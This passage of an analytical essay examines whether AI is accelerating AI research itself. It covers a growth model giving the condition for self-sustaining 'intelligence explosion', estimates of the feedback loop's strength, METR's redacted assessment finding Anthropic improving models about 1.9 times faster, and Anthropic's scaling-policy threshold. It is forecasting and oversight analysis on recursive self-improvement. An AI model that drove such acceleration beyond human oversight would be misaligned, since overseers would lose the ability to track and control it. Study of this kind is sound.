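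The model behind the forecast assumes that AI labour can't make up for scarce compute, so the forecast can't test that assumption. Compute, staff and efficiency all grew together in the past, so we can't separate their effects using historical trends alone.

The same model gives a rough way to divide compute between experiments and final runs. If efficiency rises in the long run as E^k, where E is experimental compute, the best share for final runs is 1/(1 + k). With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, k is about 1.1/1.3, or 0.85, so a little over half of research compute should go to final runs. OpenAI's share for final runs in 2024 was about 10%.

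That is a weak argument for larger runs. The estimate of k attributes efficiency gains to OpenAI's experiments, some of which came from outside the company. The formula also leaves out anything besides experiments that the other 90% paid for. Still, a company that spends only a tenth of its research compute on final runs should be able to explain what it gets from the rest.

The table assumes that the company has already run the cheap loops that clearly pay for themselves.

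| What the company finds | Where the next dollar should go |
|---|---|
| The next 1% gain costs less than 0.01 × t × C, including validation | Another cheap loop |
| Repeat runs by the same agent find almost nothing | A newer model or a person; if neither finds more, the larger run |
| Gains shrink towards zero as the test models grow | The larger run, with the existing optimiser |
| The skill is absent in small models but improves with size | The larger run |
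| Good ideas are waiting for chips | Experimental compute |
| Nobody has a reliable score for the work | An experienced researcher's time |
| A stronger agent would save more on later runs than it costs to train | The larger run, unless the company can rent an equally good model |

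## Judging whether the gains compound

A stronger agent can save more than it cost to train and still leave the next improvement as hard to find as the last. Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If a loop finds a 10% saving and efficiency then goes back to tripling, the gain is a one-off. If agents speed up research so that efficiency grows fivefold every year, growth is faster but steady. If efficiency grows threefold, then fivefold, then tenfold in successive years, with the same staff and chips, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

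After the first fivefold year, nobody could tell from the growth figures alone whether the next would be fivefold or tenfold. Predicting that would take either more years of data or a model of how strong the feedback is.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues build their model on the same research equation that METR used for the speedrun, with one more exponent:

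growth rate of efficiency = R^λ × A^(−β)

As before, R is research effort, A is the efficiency reached so far and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.

Now suppose AI does some of the research. When efficiency rises by 1%, the capability of the company's models rises by p percent. When capability rises by 1%, research effort rises by q percent. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore raises research effort by q × p percent, which speeds up growth by λ × q × p percent. But the same gain uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows growth by β percent. Progress accelerates if the first effect is larger, and dividing both by β gives the condition

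(λ/β) × q × p > 1

The first factor, λ/β, is the return to research that Ho and Whitfill tried to estimate. The second is the response of research effort to capability, and the third is the response of capability to efficiency. Their product is the strength of the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the direct effect of existing efficiency on new discoveries and its effect through AI must add up to more than 1. Rearranging that sum gives the product above.

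At a strength of exactly 1, growth stays exponential. Below 1, it slows unless staff or computing power keep growing. Most industries are below 1 even without counting AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that sectors from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

Two invented cases show the difference. In both, staff and chips stay fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. λ and β are 1, the return to research is 1 (close to their figure for OpenAI), and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 1%. In the weaker case, 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.5%, so the strength is 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the stronger case, it raises research effort by 1.2%, so the strength is 1.2.

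| Doubling of efficiency | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 10 months |
| Third | 24 months | 9 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 8 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 7 months |

The weaker loop still helps, although progress keeps slowing down. Without help from AI, each doubling in this example would take twice as long as the one before, so the fifth would take 16 years instead of four.

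In the stronger case, doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth like this, in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. No real process can reach infinity, so at least one of the three factors would have to fall first. The result might be a growth spurt like the one described for kernels.

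Fully automating research doesn't guarantee a strength above 1, although I. J. Good thought that an explosion would unquestionably follow. If AI does all the research, so that effort rises one for one with capability, but the return to research is only 0.5, the strength is 0.5 and progress slows down. A loop can also have a strength above 1 while people still do part of the work, provided the return to research is high enough.

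The shortage of experimental compute discussed earlier would lower the second factor, since more capable agents add less research when they have to wait for chips. People can be a similar bottleneck if agents lack the judgement to choose good projects. A lack of data could weaken the third factor, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress makes data go further. If so, data would be less of a limit.

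### A rough estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues quantify their condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, or about 60% of the required gain.

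The gains compound, so the gap between 9% and 15% per point widens with each point. A 15-point rise makes researchers 3.6 times as productive at 9% per point and 8.1 times as productive at 15%.

The 9% is a rough estimate based on how much AI reportedly speeds up engineers, and it is sensitive to errors in that speedup. In the 15-point example, if the true productivity gain were half the reported one, the estimate would fall from 9% to 4% per point, and if it were double, the estimate would rise to about 14%. Faster engineering also isn't the same as more productive research, which includes choosing questions and waiting for experiments.

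The 15% is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside AI companies, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the biggest unknowns. They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because they find ample evidence that the return per point has been rising.

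Ramez Naam, who writes about technology, separately estimated that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger. If he measures strength the same way, his estimate puts the loop at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.6 on the other estimate. Both estimates are below 1, but they imply very different amounts of help from AI.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also accelerate in some skills and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help a model do well at AI research and its benchmarks, from broad capabilities, which make it useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. If better algorithms improve a model's ability to find still better algorithms, AI research can speed up while the same models improve much more slowly at tasks such as managing a building project.

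An agent could become very good at tuning optimisers and kernels and still be unable to invent a new architecture. The loop would then speed up for a while and stall once further progress depended on ideas that agents couldn't find. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had this weakness. They solved almost every technical problem but chose poor research directions.

An index built from benchmarks mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and companies can train on similar tasks. A rapid rise in the index is therefore better evidence of gains in narrow capabilities than in broad ones.

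### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on a frontier company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

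Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw far more than outsiders usually do, but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

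Unreleased models affected the estimate of the acceleration. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone with access only to public models could reasonably have seen a smaller change.

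METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable ways of analysing the data, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may be understated, which would exaggerate the later change, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

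METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2.

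Anthropic staff told METR that their research has so far advanced mainly through people working with AI, and much less through agents working alone. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress from continuing over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of these changed several times during the assessment and that it has little confidence in the conclusion, so the question remains open. METR had a few weeks to look for these limits, which economists haven't managed to measure using years of published data.

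Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret even the complete evidence.

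The public evidence for the 1.9 figure is better than the evidence for the 80%, because readers can at least see what METR compared and how much its choices changed the result. For AI's share, they mostly have to trust METR's judgement. The assessment carries weight because METR could publish conclusions that Anthropic might not like, but it is still one group's reading of data from one company.

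### How much faster researchers would have to work

Anthropic's staff describe a much larger effect than a doubling. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

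There were already good reasons to distrust such answers. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In a separate survey that METR (2026) published in May, people typically said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable but three times as fast, so the same person can give a much higher number when asked about speed. METR had tentative reasons to think even the lower figures might be too high.

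It's also easy to underestimate how strong such a claim is. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, takes a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI assistance if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as writing code. The article describes such a gain as very unlikely. If so, a 12-fold gain only a few months later would be even harder to believe.

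The amount of code that Anthropic produces suggests a smaller gain. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, put this increase into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. That estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

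Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled pace and works backwards to what AI must have done for researchers:

1. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up all of the difference, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
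2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

The first step follows from adding growth rates. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth, their contribution has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, for the total to double from 1 to 2 with the other half unchanged. If they provided two thirds, a 2.5-fold rise is enough.

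The second step is much less certain. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share of research at about a third. With that share, the required gain would be the cube of the speedup, or 8 to 27 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The upper end of that range seems implausible, which suggests either that labour's share is higher than a third or that something besides labour helped. Anthropic could, for instance, have used more chips for experiments.

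Cotra notes that a 10-fold gain is surprisingly close to the staff's 12-fold estimate. The match adds little support, because the staff's number is unreliable and her own calculation could easily give a 5-fold or 20-fold gain.

Whether the loop meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition depends heavily on the 12-fold figure. If researchers really became 12 times as productive while models gained 18 points on the index, productivity rose by an average of 15% per point, which is exactly the threshold. If models gained fewer points, the loop would exceed the threshold. At 9% per point, a 12-fold gain would take 29 points. A reliable measurement of research productivity would therefore help more in judging whether the gains compound than another estimate of benchmark growth.

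Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers even more. The naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the acceleration compounds. Her third step shows that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, and it would have to grow faster still to increase that pace.

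METR's result surprised people who had studied the question closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Thezvi was surprised that so many others were surprised. Their surprise is a reason to take longer forecasts less seriously, whether they predict fast or slow progress.

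### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, also uses the doubled pace in its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

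Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the same risk report was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied 1.97.

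A company can't measure the difference between 1.97 and 2 when the uncertainty runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so "about 2" would have been a fairer summary for the public. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

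By early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before doing so, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

Her reading is plausible, but METR's figure doesn't establish it. METR compares the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If an earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the current pace would be 1.6 times that rate instead of 1.9. METR also estimates that about a fifth of the acceleration came from causes other than AI, but the policy requires only that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI, so a share of 80% could be enough.

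Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the threshold.

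His defence of the redactions is reasonable for the technical causes of the speedup. It is weaker for overall quantities, such as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, because competitors could learn little from them about how to achieve similar gains. Cunningham and colleagues chose the useful data on their list partly because they thought companies could feasibly share it.

### Why a doubled pace doesn't settle the question

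A loop can double the pace of progress without being self-sustaining. Suppose that growth in staff and chips alone would raise efficiency at a rate g, and that the loop has a strength S below 1. Progress at a rate G then adds S × G through the extra research that better models do. In the long run

G = g + S × G, and therefore G = g/(1 − S)

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no loop |
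|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

A loop with half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration therefore doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which then stays constant. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, g would fall to zero and progress would gradually slow.

The rough estimates fit together fairly well on this basis. At 60% of the required strength, the loop would make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast in the long run, which is within the range Cotra thinks is needed to double the pace of capabilities progress. Some of this agreement is luck, because training compute also feeds the loop and the pace takes time to reach its long-run level. A company that reached that pace within a year may have a stronger loop than the table suggests. Naam's figure of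 0.1 to 0.2 for the loop's strength would raise the pace by at most a quarter, which fits only the lowest of METR's estimates.

Growing inputs make the result harder to interpret. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute could still have been growing at its old rate. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if training compute stopped growing. Chips for experiments and for running agents are inputs too, so a sceptic can still argue that capital spending drives much of the progress. The effects of spending and AI are also hard to separate, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback from revenue to chips in a richer version of their model. It could keep progress accelerating for years, but only while investors kept funding it and there was enough power.

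Another problem is that METR's measurement relies on benchmarks of well-specified tasks. If models improved twice as fast at these tasks but no faster at choosing research directions, AI would speed up the easier parts of research, and the harder parts would then limit the pace. METR thinks the index may overstate real improvement, but that its estimate could also be too low if AI automates more of the research.

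The pace over the coming year will be more informative than the doubling. If the loop is below 1, the pace should level off as long as staff and compute keep growing at their old rates. If it is above 1, the pace should keep rising even if their growth slows. But METR's interval from a year of data was 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone could hardly distinguish a pace that stays at 2 from one that climbs to 2.5.

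A company could get a clearer answer from an experiment on part of its research. It could give several teams fixed staff and chips, let only some of them use each new model, and compare their gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the teams with new models improve faster by a constant factor, AI has made their progress faster but still steady. If the factor grows with each model, the second term in the condition is large, and the company can check whether it outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
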